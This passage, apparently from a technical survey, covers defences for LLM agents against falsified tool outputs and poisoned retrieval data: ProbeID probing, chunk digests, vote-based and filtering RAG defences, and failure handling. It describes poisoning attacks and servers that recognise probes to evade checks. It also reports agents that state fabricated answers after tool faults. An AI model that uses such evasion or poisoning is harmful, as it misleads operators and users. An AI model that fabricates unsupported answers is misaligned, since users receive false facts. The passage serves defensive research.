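
The number of probes needed therefore depends on how distance is measured. If a false tool changes only the revenue in every four-field record, the margin is 0.25 and ten candidates need 192 probes. A simpler measure, which scores a response 1 if anything differs and 0 otherwise, raises the margin to 1, so 12 probes are enough.

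Exact comparison works badly for tools whose answers vary for harmless reasons. In an experiment with five candidate tools, Chen and colleagues randomly altered each value in the responses with 20 percent probability. Exact comparison then picked the right tool in 64 percent of cases, while ProbeID's graded distance did so in 93 percent. Maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test that compares the responses as whole sets, picked it in 95 percent.

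The bound assumes that the right tool is among the candidates, that the probes are random, and that one probe doesn't affect the response to the next. A tool that remembers earlier calls violates the last assumption. For example, a counter that adds one on every call never gives the same answer twice. ProbeID could check such a counter only by starting a fresh copy for each round of tests.

### Corrupted results and perfect scores

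Chen and colleagues also tested ProbeID with a working agent on 16 tasks from the benchmark MCP-Bench. They replaced the servers' tools with versions that had the same descriptions, and some of these replacements returned altered data. To find every false value, they resent each of the agent's calls to the genuine tool with the same inputs.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned corrupted data | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
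| Tasks with at least one such call | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | None | 102 |

ProbeID refused no calls when the servers were honest. But more than half of the tasks still received false data, and all of it came from two tools whose changes the probes had not reached.

One of these tools worked with tensors, which are tables of numbers that a user first has to create. The probes queried a tensor that had never been created, so they couldn't reveal the wrong values that the altered tool returned for existing tensors. The other tool converted measurements in batches. Its schema allowed only seven different probes, and none triggered the altered behaviour. Both tools had a distance of exactly zero from their references, so repeating the probes would never have revealed the changes.

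An operator could close such gaps by writing some probes by hand, starting with one that creates a tensor. Recorded calls from real tasks would also help, because they show how agents use the tool. For a revenue tool, a probe about an old quarter may miss a fault that affects only the newest column.

The benchmark's task-success score was perfect with and without the altered tools, and with and without ProbeID. The score measured only whether the agent appeared to complete the task, and an agent that calculates with a wrong number can still produce a complete answer. An operator who monitored only this score would have missed the altered tools.

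For the eight altered tools that the probes could reach, exact comparison accepted the false version 15.4 percent of the time with 8 probes, 0.6 percent with 32, and never with 64. The graded distance needed 512 probes. ProbeID can save calls by sending probes in stages and stopping once the result is clear. Using this approach with exact comparison, it rejected these altered tools after an average of 12.5 probes.

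Changes that affect few inputs are harder to detect. In a further study with new tools, ProbeID sent every recorded probe but, at its standard threshold, still missed a change to one input in twenty on 14 of 22 tools. After seeing these results, Chen and colleagues added more sensitive thresholds, which detected such changes.

### Changes without an attack

To find out how often real tools change, Chen and colleagues recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers. They fixed the version of each server and sent the same probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation:

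- Three weather tools returned updated content, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation moved from a distance of 0.10 to 1.00 by day 55, though its recorded version had stayed the same.
- Three tools changed after a reinstallation. Their software accepted a range of versions of another library, and a newer version of that library worded its error messages differently.

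None of these changes is evidence of an attack, but they show that a tool's answers can change even when its version is fixed. The servers came from a screened selection of popular, read-only tools that need no account, so 7 in 59 isn't an estimate for all MCP tools. Sixteen of the tools also gave varying answers to the same question from the start, so an operator has to measure normal variation before setting a threshold.

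A probe can show that a tool has changed, but not whether the change is legitimate. In the study with new tools, the sharper version of the graded distance rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer. Someone then has to review the change and record a new reference. *MCPShield* (2026), another monitoring scheme, leaves part of this judgment to a language model, which compares recent calls with an early period and scores the change from 1 to 5. The model's instructions include that a new web domain or a different number of tools may be harmless.

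### A server that recognises the test

A dishonest server can pass every probe if it recognises the probes and answers them honestly. Recognising them is easy when the operator sends the same questions every time. Chen and colleagues simulated a server that could recognise a fixed set of probes, and no number of those probes exposed it.

Secret random samples work better. If the server answers honestly on a share *ρ* of possible inputs, chosen in advance, the chance that at least one of *m* random probes exposes it is 1 − *ρ*^*m*. Four probes have a 94 percent chance of exposing a server that is honest on half of the inputs. If the server is honest on 90 percent, the chance is only 34 percent with four probes and 81 percent with sixteen. Experiments on a live tool gave similar results.

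The probes gradually lose their secrecy because the server receives every probe it answers. In the agent test, ProbeID used all the recorded probes of a tool at each check, up to 512, so a server could have collected them in one round. Using a smaller sample for each check and regularly adding new probes both slow this down.

A server might also recognise the test without knowing the questions. Hundreds of calls in quick succession, many with extreme values, don't look like an agent researching a company. The formula doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that which queries the server answers falsely is settled before the probes arrive. The operator can make the probes harder to recognise by sending them from the same account and network as the agents, spacing them out, and phrasing them like real requests.

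A server that returns false figures only for the newest quarter will pass every probe with a known answer, because those probes all cover older quarters. The operator can catch it by keeping a random sample of the answers given to real agents and comparing them with the official filings once those are published. The server can't treat the sampled calls differently, because they are ordinary calls. The agent may already have used the false figure by then, so this check protects later users more than the first one.

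### A baseline recorded too late

Known-answer probes and monitors like SHIELD compare a tool with its past behavior, so they miss a compromise that occurred before the operator recorded the baseline. If the vendor's database already listed $450 million instead of the correct $540 million, the baseline records $450 million as the expected answer. The tool then passes every probe until someone corrects the figure, which triggers an alert.

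Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that an attacker who returns false data from the start can spoil the monitor's baseline, while one who waits gives the monitor time to learn what honest answers look like. SHIELD learns its baseline from the early calls of each session, so this problem can return every session. If a server began returning false data last week, today's session would start with false data, and SHIELD would probably treat it as normal. A baseline saved from earlier sessions would avoid this.

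For the revenue tool, the operator can check the recorded answers against the company's filings before accepting them as a reference. Where no official source exists, answers from an unrelated vendor or from old logs can expose some errors. Whenever a legitimate update requires a new reference, the operator should repeat the check and keep the old reference. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a false value among the expected changes, and the operator could approve it.

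## Where do the checks belong in retrieval-augmented generation?

In RAG, the data usually come from a document store that the operator builds in advance, so the operator can check them at several points before the model reads them. Suppose the store includes Example Corp's second-quarter filing, which reports revenue of $540 million. Software downloads the filing, extracts the text and splits it into chunks, the passages that a later search can return. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. An index stores the embeddings for quick searching.

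When a user asks about revenue, the retriever embeds the question and finds the chunks with the closest embeddings. The model then reads and cites those chunks. Different things can go wrong at each stage, so each stage needs its own check.

| Stage | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Verify the publisher's signature or digest, and compare key figures with the official register | A false document comes from a source that has neither |
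| Text extraction | Extract the text with a second program and compare the numbers | Both programs make the same mistake |
| Splitting | Record each chunk's digest, source and position | The split separates a number from the heading that gives its period |
| Embedding | Recompute a sample of embeddings and compare them within a tolerance | The text itself was false |
| Indexing | Compare the index with a protected list of chunks | A false chunk was on the list from the start |
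| Retrieval | Recompute each chunk's digest, then filter the passages or take a vote among them | An attacker controls most of the passages |
| Prompt assembly | Log a digest of the finished prompt | The prompt already contains a false passage |
| Answer | Check that each number appears in a retrieved chunk | The number is genuine but has a different meaning |
| Citation | Check that the cited chunk supports the claim, and trace it to the filing | The filing itself is false |

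Errors in text extraction are easy to overlook because the file stays intact. The filing's table shows revenue of $540 million next to $500 million for a year earlier, and a program that misreads the columns can attach the wrong number to the quarter. A web page can also contain invisible text, such as white letters on a white background, which the program may copy. Splitting can then put a row of numbers in a different chunk from the heading with the dates. A chunk's digest can't reveal these errors, because the operator computes it after they occur. Comparing the extracted revenue with the company's XBRL data would expose a wrong number.

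### A digest for every chunk

The digest of the downloaded filing covers only the bytes of that file. If someone with access to the document store changes 540 to 450 in a chunk, the file still matches its digest, but the model reads the chunk and never opens the file. Each chunk therefore needs a record of its own:

```
source digest   SHA-256 of the filing as downloaded
extractor       name and version of the extraction program
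position        characters 18,200 to 19,450 of the extracted text
labels          Example Corp, quarter ended June 30, 2026
text digest     SHA-256 of the chunk's text
```

The source digest ties the chunk to one version of the filing. With the chunk's position and the extractor's version, an auditor can extract the text again and find the same chunk. The extractor's version matters because a newer one may place line breaks differently, which changes the digests.

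The labels need protection too, because an attacker could relabel the first-quarter chunk, which correctly says $450 million, as the second quarter. The operator should hash the whole record and protect the hash from anyone who can write to the index, for example by signing it or keeping a Merkle root outside the index.

When the retriever returns a chunk, the runtime hashes the text it received and compares the hash with the chunk's protected record. It rejects any chunk that doesn't match its record or doesn't have one.

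| What happened to the store | Result of the check at retrieval |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the chunk from 540 to 450 | Fails |
| Someone added a new chunk directly to the index | Fails, because it has no record |
| Someone relabelled the first-quarter chunk | Fails, if the record covers the labels |
| Someone deleted the second-quarter chunk | Passes for whatever chunks the retriever returns instead |
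| Someone changed a chunk's embedding but not its text | Passes |
| The operator collected a false document | Passes |

Deleting a chunk can cause a wrong answer because the retriever always returns the closest chunks it can find. If the second-quarter chunk is missing, the closest may be the first-quarter one, and the model may report that quarter's $450 million instead. The operator can detect deletions by regularly comparing the whole index with the list of records.

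The runtime should check the exact text that it puts in the prompt. Some systems summarise or shorten the passages to save space. If they do so after the check, the digests no longer match the text the model reads, and a digest of the original can't show whether a summary is accurate.

### Why an embedding can't serve as a digest

A good digest changes completely when one character of the text changes. An embedding is also a fixed-length value computed from text, but a good one barely changes if the subject stays the same. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) gives the example of one sentence that places Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet and another that places it in Spain. A retriever treats them as similar because both are about the mountain's location. It would do the same with two sentences that give Example Corp's revenue as $540 million and $450 million.

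Some retrievers even learn to ignore missing text. Contriever, a widely used one, is trained to treat a random portion of a document as equivalent to the whole.

Embeddings can also change when the text doesn't. A new version of the embedding model produces different numbers for the same chunk, and different hardware can cause small rounding differences. An operator who recomputes embeddings to look for tampering therefore has to use the same model and allow for small differences. Comparing the results with the stored embeddings can reveal that someone has moved the first-quarter chunk's embedding closer to questions about the second quarter, which checking the chunk's text digest would miss.

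### False documents that pass every digest

As with the Wikipedia snapshots, a digest recorded at collection can't show that a document was already false. *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, introduced the attack model that most later studies use. The attacker can't edit existing documents but can publish new ones where the operator's software will collect them, for example on Wikipedia or through a data vendor. For the attack to work, the retriever must rank the poisoned passage among the closest matches for the target question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it.

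The attacker might publish a page that gives Example Corp's second-quarter revenue as $450 million. The operator's software records the digests of the page's chunks, and they match at every later stage because nobody changes the text after that.

The damage depends on how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted five passages for each of 100 target questions per dataset, in a system that normally retrieved five. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 answered none of the questions correctly. Removing duplicates by comparing hashes misses planted texts that differ by even one word, and it raised accuracy to only 13 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

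*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attack, with one poisoned passage among eight. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, still gave the attacker's answer for 18 to 48 percent of questions. Both models date from 2023, so current ones may do better, but models from 2026 also varied widely in the earlier test with planted search results.

### Answering from each passage separately

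When the model reads all the passages together, one of them can change how it treats the rest. Tan and colleagues describe an attack called CorruptRAG, in which a single planted text claims that the correct answer is outdated and offers a false update. Isolate-then-aggregate defences prevent this by keeping the passages apart:

1. The retriever returns ten passages.
2. The model answers the question ten times, each time from one passage alone. Software drops any reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer.
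3. The software converts the answers to one form, so that "$540m" and "540 million dollars" count as the same.
4. It counts the answers and returns the most common one.

Suppose seven passages give $540 million, two give the previous quarter's $450 million and one gives another figure. An attacker then replaces some of the seven with passages that say $450 million:

| Passages replaced | Votes for $540 million | Votes for $450 million | Other | Result |
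|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Correct |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | False |

In the worst case, each replacement takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. If the leading answer has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂, the result is safe against *r* replacements as long as:

```
2r < v1 - v2
```

Here the lead is five votes, so the result holds after two replacements but not three. The model reads each passage alone, so a planted passage can change only its own vote, however it is worded. The guarantee therefore also holds against an attacker who knows the defence.

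The guarantee requires enough passages that can each answer the question alone. A small company's revenue may appear in only one filing. Cheng and colleagues found that most of the questions they examined had no more than five relevant clean texts. One passage can't answer a question about revenue growth if this year's figure and last year's are in different passages. The passages must also be independent, since seven copies of one press release would all repeat any error in it.

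### From RobustRAG to PRA-RAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues brought this approach to RAG in 2024 with RobustRAG. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords instead. It keeps each keyword that appears in enough of the separate answers, and the model writes a final answer from the keywords that remain. In the example, with a threshold of five, "540" stays and "450" drops out after two replacements, but after three, "450" stays and "540" drops out.

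RobustRAG gives every passage the same weight. ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 system by Shen, Imana and colleagues, also uses each passage's rank in the search results. It compares the separate answers in pairs, marks the pairs that contradict each other, and looks for the largest group of answers with no contradictions. In the example, this is the group of seven. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

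When there are many passages, ReliabilityRAG draws small samples that favour higher-ranked passages and combines the answers from those samples. Favouring higher ranks makes sense for web search, where search engines have long worked to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. It helps less in a document store that ranks passages only by similarity to the question, because an attacker can write a passage that closely resembles the question.

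PRA-RAG avoids the separate answers by comparing embeddings before the model writes anything:

1. The retriever returns more passages than the model needs, such as eight.
2. The software forms every possible group of three, which gives 56 groups.
3. It joins the embeddings in each group into one long vector.
4. It chooses the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of all the groups.
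5. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in that group, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes the average to the model.

The method assumes that clean groups resemble one another, so the centre of the majority should be clean. Most groups must therefore be clean, and one poisoned passage spoils every group that contains it. With one poisoned passage among eight, 35 of the 56 possible groups of three are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the guarantee no longer applies. If all eight passages gave the correct answer, a simple vote among them would still return it after three were replaced.

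Retrieving 20 passages raises the limit to three poisoned passages. Tan and colleagues also tested 20 passages with four poisoned, which leaves slightly less than half of the groups of three clean. Attacks still succeeded no more than 2 percent of the time, so the method can work beyond its guarantee, at least against attackers who haven't adapted to it.

They compared PRA-RAG with RobustRAG's keyword version on two sets of search queries, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and on HotpotQA. One passage in eight was poisoned. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

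| Model and questions | No defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 26 / 46 | 66 / 9 | 62 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 33 / 18 | 66 / 12 | 63 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 17 / 48 | 56 / 24 | 37 / 3 |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 31 / 45 | 40 / 8 | 49 / 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 35 / 33 | 40 / 7 | 68 / 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 23 / 43 | 31 / 10 | 49 / 0 |

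PRA-RAG always stopped more attacks than RobustRAG, but with Mistral-7B it gave fewer correct answers, especially on HotpotQA. On clean data, PRA-RAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points and Vicuna-7B's by 5 to 14. RobustRAG slightly improved Mistral-7B's clean accuracy and lowered Vicuna-7B's by 11 to 19 points.

PRA-RAG was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. That advantage shrinks with more passages. With 16 passages there are 560 groups, and the time rises to 68 seconds. Sampling 200 of the groups cuts the time to about 11 seconds but weakens the guarantee, because the proof for sampling shows only that the sampled region is probably no larger than the true one. The software may therefore underestimate how far an attack could move the result.

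Even the full guarantee covers less than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which poisoned passages can shift the averaged embedding, but doesn't show that the answer is correct. In the tests, the limit under attack ranged from 48 to 134 degrees. Many of these limits rule out very little, because two embeddings 90 degrees apart already have no measurable similarity.

The method also needs poisoned groups to be separate from clean ones. *PRA-RAG* says in its main text that the method doesn't assume strict separation, but calls the separation condition necessary in an appendix. Two passages that differ only in whether they say 540 or 450 have almost the same embedding, so the method can't easily tell them apart. Averaging also prevents the model from seeing the original text, which makes an exact figure harder to preserve and cite.

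Tan and colleagues tested four published attacks but none designed to defeat PRA-RAG. An attacker who knew the method could try to write a passage whose embedding falls near those of the clean passages.

### Filtering out suspicious passages

Other defences try to remove poisoned passages before the model gives its final answer. Two unrelated systems of this kind are called RAGuard, one by Cheng and colleagues and the other by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (*RAGuard*, 2026). The table gives each system's main results, but the measures differ too much for a direct ranking.

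| Filter | Attacks | Genuine material lost | Tested against attackers who knew the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart | Retriever returned a poisoned document for 0–14% of questions, down from 10–95% | Retriever found a relevant document 16–37 points less often | No |
| RAGMask | Same measure: 0–9%, down from 10–95% | Same measure: 9–20 points less often | No |
| RAGuard (Cheng) | 3–8% of PoisonedRAG passages got through | Removed 2–10% of clean passages | Yes, with two kinds of rewritten text |
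| RAGuard (Kumar) | Poisoned passage outranked the genuine one and misled the model in 0% of cases, down from 10.1% | No change in how often the genuine passage was in the top five, with the ordinary retriever | No |

RAGPart and RAGMask look for text that someone has added to an irrelevant document to get it retrieved. RAGPart splits each document into five fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings of every set of three. It then searches the ten resulting versions of the store and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

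Suppose two of a document's five fragments are poisoned. Nine of the ten possible sets of three fragments include at least one poisoned fragment, but only three include both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume in their proof that a single poisoned fragment is too weak to dominate an average of three. If so, most versions of the document will rank low.

RAGMask hides a few words of a retrieved document at a time and measures the document's similarity to the question again. If the similarity falls sharply, it deletes those words and ranks the documents again. In one test on questions about finance, a strict threshold for deletion let 7 percent of attacks through, compared with 95 percent without the filter. But the share of questions for which the retriever found a relevant document fell from 74 to 66 percent. A looser threshold kept that share at 74 percent but let 49 percent of attacks through.

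RAGPart needs ten embeddings for each document, but most of the work happens in advance. RAGMask has to run the embedding model many times for each question.

Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither filter can catch a false document that is relevant to the question without added text. For example, a false page that says "Example Corp's second-quarter revenue was $450 million" already matches a question about that revenue. They also designed a stronger attack that uses fluent text, but they trained it to fool the retriever rather than the defences.

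Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard retrieves 15 passages instead of 5 and splits each in two. It measures each half's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability. RAGuard removes a passage if either half has unusually high perplexity, if the two halves' perplexities differ by an unusual amount, or if the passage is suspiciously similar to the question. It then passes up to five of the remaining passages to the model.

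Under the PoisonedRAG attack, accuracy rose from zero to between 97 and 99.9 percent on the three main datasets, with little extra running time. RobustRAG reached only 53 to 63 percent in the same comparison. However, each team chose the conditions under which it tested rival defenses, and five planted passages per question can easily outnumber the clean ones.

The similarity filter that was tested probably worked differently from the one described. The described filter sets its cut-off from 1,000 texts picked at random from the store, so that only the most similar 2.5 percent would exceed it. But the 15 passages closest to a question, out of millions, would nearly all exceed that cut-off, including the genuine ones. Such a filter would remove almost everything, yet the reported loss was at most 10 percent. The theoretical guarantee doesn't help either, because its formula, as printed, guarantees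 no more than about 3 percent accuracy when the model reads five passages.

Cheng and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the filters. GPT-4 wrote new poisoned passages in one test, and people rewrote passages in another. Accuracy stayed at 97 percent or higher. But on Natural Questions, the filter caught 98 percent of the passages rewritten by people and 96 percent of the originals, so the rewriting evidently didn't help the attacker. In a tougher test, the attacker would adjust each passage until it passed the filters.

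Pathmanathan and colleagues' results suggest that poisoned text can look more natural than genuine text when judged by perplexity. Ordinary documents in their test had an average perplexity of 143, while fluent poisoned ones scored 74 or less. They measured whole documents, though, and Cheng and colleagues found that comparing the two halves of a document works better.

Kumar and colleagues' RAGuard instead examines how each passage affects the answer. The model answers once with all five passages and then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Each passage gets a score:

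```
score = (1 - similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × max(0, fall in uncertainty)
```

The system compares the model's answers with and without each passage. A passage scores high if removing it changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain. The system drops the highest-scoring passage before the model gives its final answer.

The method needs six model calls per question instead of one. Kumar and colleagues also trained the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower, but this alone reduced attack success only from 10.1 to 7.2 percent. With the trained retriever and more poison in the data, the filter reduced the share of questions for which the genuine passage was among the top five from 31.8 to 27.4 percent.

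The zero in the table comes from small samples, because each test condition had only 33 to 190 questions that the attack could affect. With no successes in 190 attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 1.6 percent, and with none in 33 it could be almost 9 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

Coordinated passages are a bigger problem. If $450 million appears in two of the five passages, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so neither gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues describe this weakness and propose removing passages in several rounds, but report no results for this fix. They also haven't tested their system against PoisonedRAG, which usually plants five passages per question.

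The filter can also remove the best evidence. If the genuine filing is the only one of the five passages that contains Example Corp's revenue, leaving it out changes the answer the most, so it would get the highest score.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

When someone discovers that an answer was false, the operator can use the same leave-one-out method to find the passage responsible. Suppose the model answered $450 million, the correct answer was $540 million, and the log lists the five passages the model read. The operator runs the question five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. If the answer changes to $540 million when one passage is missing, that passage probably caused the error.

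An investigation can take longer than a live filter, so the operator can also try removing passages two at a time. Five passages form only ten pairs, and removing both planted passages should change the answer even if removing one doesn't. If the system used isolate-then-aggregate, the operator can already see in the log which passages produced the $450 million answer.

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to search for the poisoned texts. It retrieves candidates in several rounds and has the model judge which ones could have caused the false answer. When Tan and colleagues tested it as a defence, attacks succeeded for 3 to 10 percent of questions. On clean data, the defence lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 61 to 41 percent but slightly raised it on MS MARCO. They didn't test attackers who knew about RAGForensics. If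 one passage gives a figure of $450 million and another gives $540 million, and both read naturally, a language model has little basis for choosing between them.

If the chunk responsible for an error no longer matches its record, someone changed it after collection, and the operator can restore it from the original filing. If it still matches, the error was there when the operator made the record. The operator can then use the source digest and position to find the downloaded document and check whether the document itself was false or the extraction program misread it. If the document was false, the operator can remove all its chunks, use the logs to find earlier answers that relied on them, and examine other documents from the same source.

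## What should a system do when a check fails, and what does checking cost?

When a check fails, the runtime knows that something doesn't match, but usually not why. Suppose a vendor's tool returns revenue of $450 million and the company's filing lists $540 million. The runtime can retry the call, switch to another source, show both values, abstain, ask a person, or stop whatever the agent was about to do with the figure. The best choice depends on which check failed:

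| Failed check | What to do first | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| The digest doesn't match | Fetch the file again, bypassing any cache | Discard it and get the original from its publisher |
| The signature is invalid or missing | Reject the result and retry once by another route | Switch source and alert the operator |
| The value differs from the official source | Look for a different period, unit, scope or version | Use the official value, show both, or ask a person |
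| The value is unusual but breaks no rule | Get the same fact from an independent source | Mark it as unconfirmed and hold any costly action |

If a damaged download caused the digest mismatch, downloading the data again will solve the problem. If the new copy also fails the check, the publisher may have released a new version.

If a signature is invalid, the runtime can check whether the signer has replaced its key. It should look for the new key only in a place it already trusts, never in the response that failed.

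If the vendor's figure disagrees with the filing and both describe the same quarter in the same terms, the runtime can use the filing. Showing both makes sense when each could be right, such as an original figure and a restated one. The runtime should not reject an unusual value right away, because a company's revenue sometimes does fall by half.

Stopping suits actions that the agent can't undo, such as buying shares. A draft report can go ahead with the figure marked as unconfirmed.

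Retrying works for temporary faults but not for an edited database, so the runtime needs a limit on retries. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 maths problems and falsified at most one tool result per attempt. After an agent explicitly detected the false result, restarting the problem led to the right answer in all 81 graded attempts.

The runtime should also keep a rejected value out of the model's input, since the financial agents in *Sell Me This Stock* went on using data they had recognised as manipulated. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a system for agents that analyse satellite and other remote-sensing images, withholds rejected tool results from the model and gives it only the reason for the rejection. When the evidence is merely insufficient, the agent may make up to three follow-up calls.

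### Corrections instead of blocks

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested what agents do after a tool fails and whether a second model can help. Their testbed has eight tools, which work with real files, databases, a local web server and a limited command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it. The testbed makes a chosen call fail in one of nine ways, such as denying access, timing out or returning only part of the data.

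Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. They reached the correct answer in 45.6 percent of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1 percent. In the other 17.3 percent they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the study calls fabrication.

How often agents fabricated depended heavily on the kind of fault. They fabricated in 15 percent of runs when a tool denied access and in 38 percent when it returned partial data. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for that, since the agent correctly added up the rows it had.

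In a separate experiment, the team kept the failing call the same and varied only what it returned:

| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

A runtime that withholds a suspicious value should therefore tell the model plainly that the value is unavailable.

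The second model, called the monitor, starts watching once an error appears and can send the agent advice up to five times. Its instructions match the advice to the fault. The agent should retry a timeout once or twice, but should not retry a denied request. It should retry damaged or partial data once and then treat them as unavailable. Before the agent submits its answer, the system also runs a series of checks:

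1. For totals, averages and counts, software recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. For other answers, software looks for the main values in the tool results and objects if it finds none of them.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the system asks the agent to state one.
4. The monitor then judges whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

When the check objects to an answer, the agent receives a correction and may revise once. The objection doesn't block the answer, so a correct answer can survive a mistaken objection. This matters because an early version of the check, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, often objected to correct answers. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 were to wrong ones.

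With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. The monitor is a stronger model than any of the agents, which may explain part of the gain. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test a version that blocks answers outright, so it's unclear how much the softer response contributed. One agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated less, but its correct recovery fell by 5.7 points.

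The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because the tool had reported no error. The study covers faults, not deliberate deception. Like signed receipts, these checks compare the answer with the tool result, so an answer that repeats an attacker's false figure would pass.

### Why most alarms can be false

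Detecting more alterations requires checks that also work when the tool reports success, and some of these checks will flag correct data. Suppose that one tool result in 10,000 contains an alteration. A check catches 95 percent of alterations and wrongly flags 1 percent of unaltered results. Over a million results, this gives:

| | Altered | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

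Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 percent) are real. The check is fairly accurate, but unaltered results are so common that the 1 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber the altered results.

Improving detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the check caught all 100 alterations, that share would be only 0.99 percent. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 8.7 percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that looks for intruders in computer systems.

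False alarms are the biggest problem for statistical monitors. The SHIELD monitor flagged 7.7 percent of honest calls in its tests. At that rate, even if a monitor caught every alteration, only about 0.13 percent of its alarms would be correct. Digests raise false alarms only when harmless changes alter the bytes, and using a canonical form prevents many of these alarms.

An operator needs many trials to measure a low false-alarm rate. When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi made agents reconsider every answer, each model wrongly distrusted a correct tool result in one of 31 clean trials, or 3.2 percent. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to about 17 percent. Showing that a rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials with no false alarms.

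The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often errors occur. In three sets of remote-sensing tasks, *RSure-Agent* found that 23 to 41 percent of the tasks that relied on tool results had at least one wrong result that raised no error. Most were ordinary mistakes in reading images, such as miscounted objects. If 23 percent of results were wrong, about 97 percent of the alarms from the check in the example would be real.

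### When is an answer worth holding?

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a delay if a mistake would be expensive. The runtime should hold the answer when:

```
probability of alteration × loss if altered > cost of holding
```

After an alarm, the probability that the figure is wrong is 0.94 percent. If a person can review it for $5, holding it for review is worthwhile when using a wrong figure would lose more than $5 / 0.0094, or about $530. A wrong number in an internal summary might cost $50 to correct, so the expected loss is 47 cents and the review isn't worth it. A share purchase that could lose $20,000 has an expected loss of $188, so the review is worth it.

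The rule assumes that reviewers always find the error. If they found only 80 percent of errors, the threshold would rise to about $660. The rule also assumes that alterations are equally likely everywhere, but attackers choose their targets. An alteration may be much more likely in a figure that decides a large trade, so the operator should assume a higher rate for such figures.

A second check with the same accuracy changes the result considerably, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

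| What the runtime knows | Chance of alteration | A $5 review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| It has run no check | 0.01% | $50,000 |
| One check passed | 0.0005% | About $990,000 |
| One check raised an alarm | 0.94% | About $530 |
| One raised an alarm, the other passed | 0.05% | About $10,400 |
| Both raised an alarm | 47% | About $11 |

The runtime needs to run the second check only on the 10,094 results that the first one flagged. About 190 of these would fail both checks, and about 90 of the 190 would be real alterations. Reviewing the 190 would cost about $950, compared with about $50,000 for reviewing every alarm from the first check. However, the second check would miss five of the 95 alterations that the first one caught.

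As with data vendors, agreement between two checks is weaker evidence when they share errors. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, for example because both used the same outdated register, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms raised by both checks would be real.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, work out when a further check is worth running at all. A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. Under suitable conditions, the best decision moves from proceeding to checking to abstaining as the possible loss grows. The revenue figure from the example shows the same pattern if one check has flagged it and a second costs one cent:

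| Loss if the figure is false | Best response to the first alarm |
|---|---|
| Under about $12 | Use the figure |
| About $12 to $10,400 | Run the second check, and ask a person only if it also raises an alarm |
| Over about $10,400 | Ask a person at once |

For the largest losses, the second check is useless because the runtime would want a review even if the check passed.

Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle for agents that rely on stored memories, which can go out of date like a vendor's data. It cut the average cost of checking by 34 percent compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. By the study's measure, neither policy approved any harmful actions, but the gate allowed only 44 percent of proposed actions.

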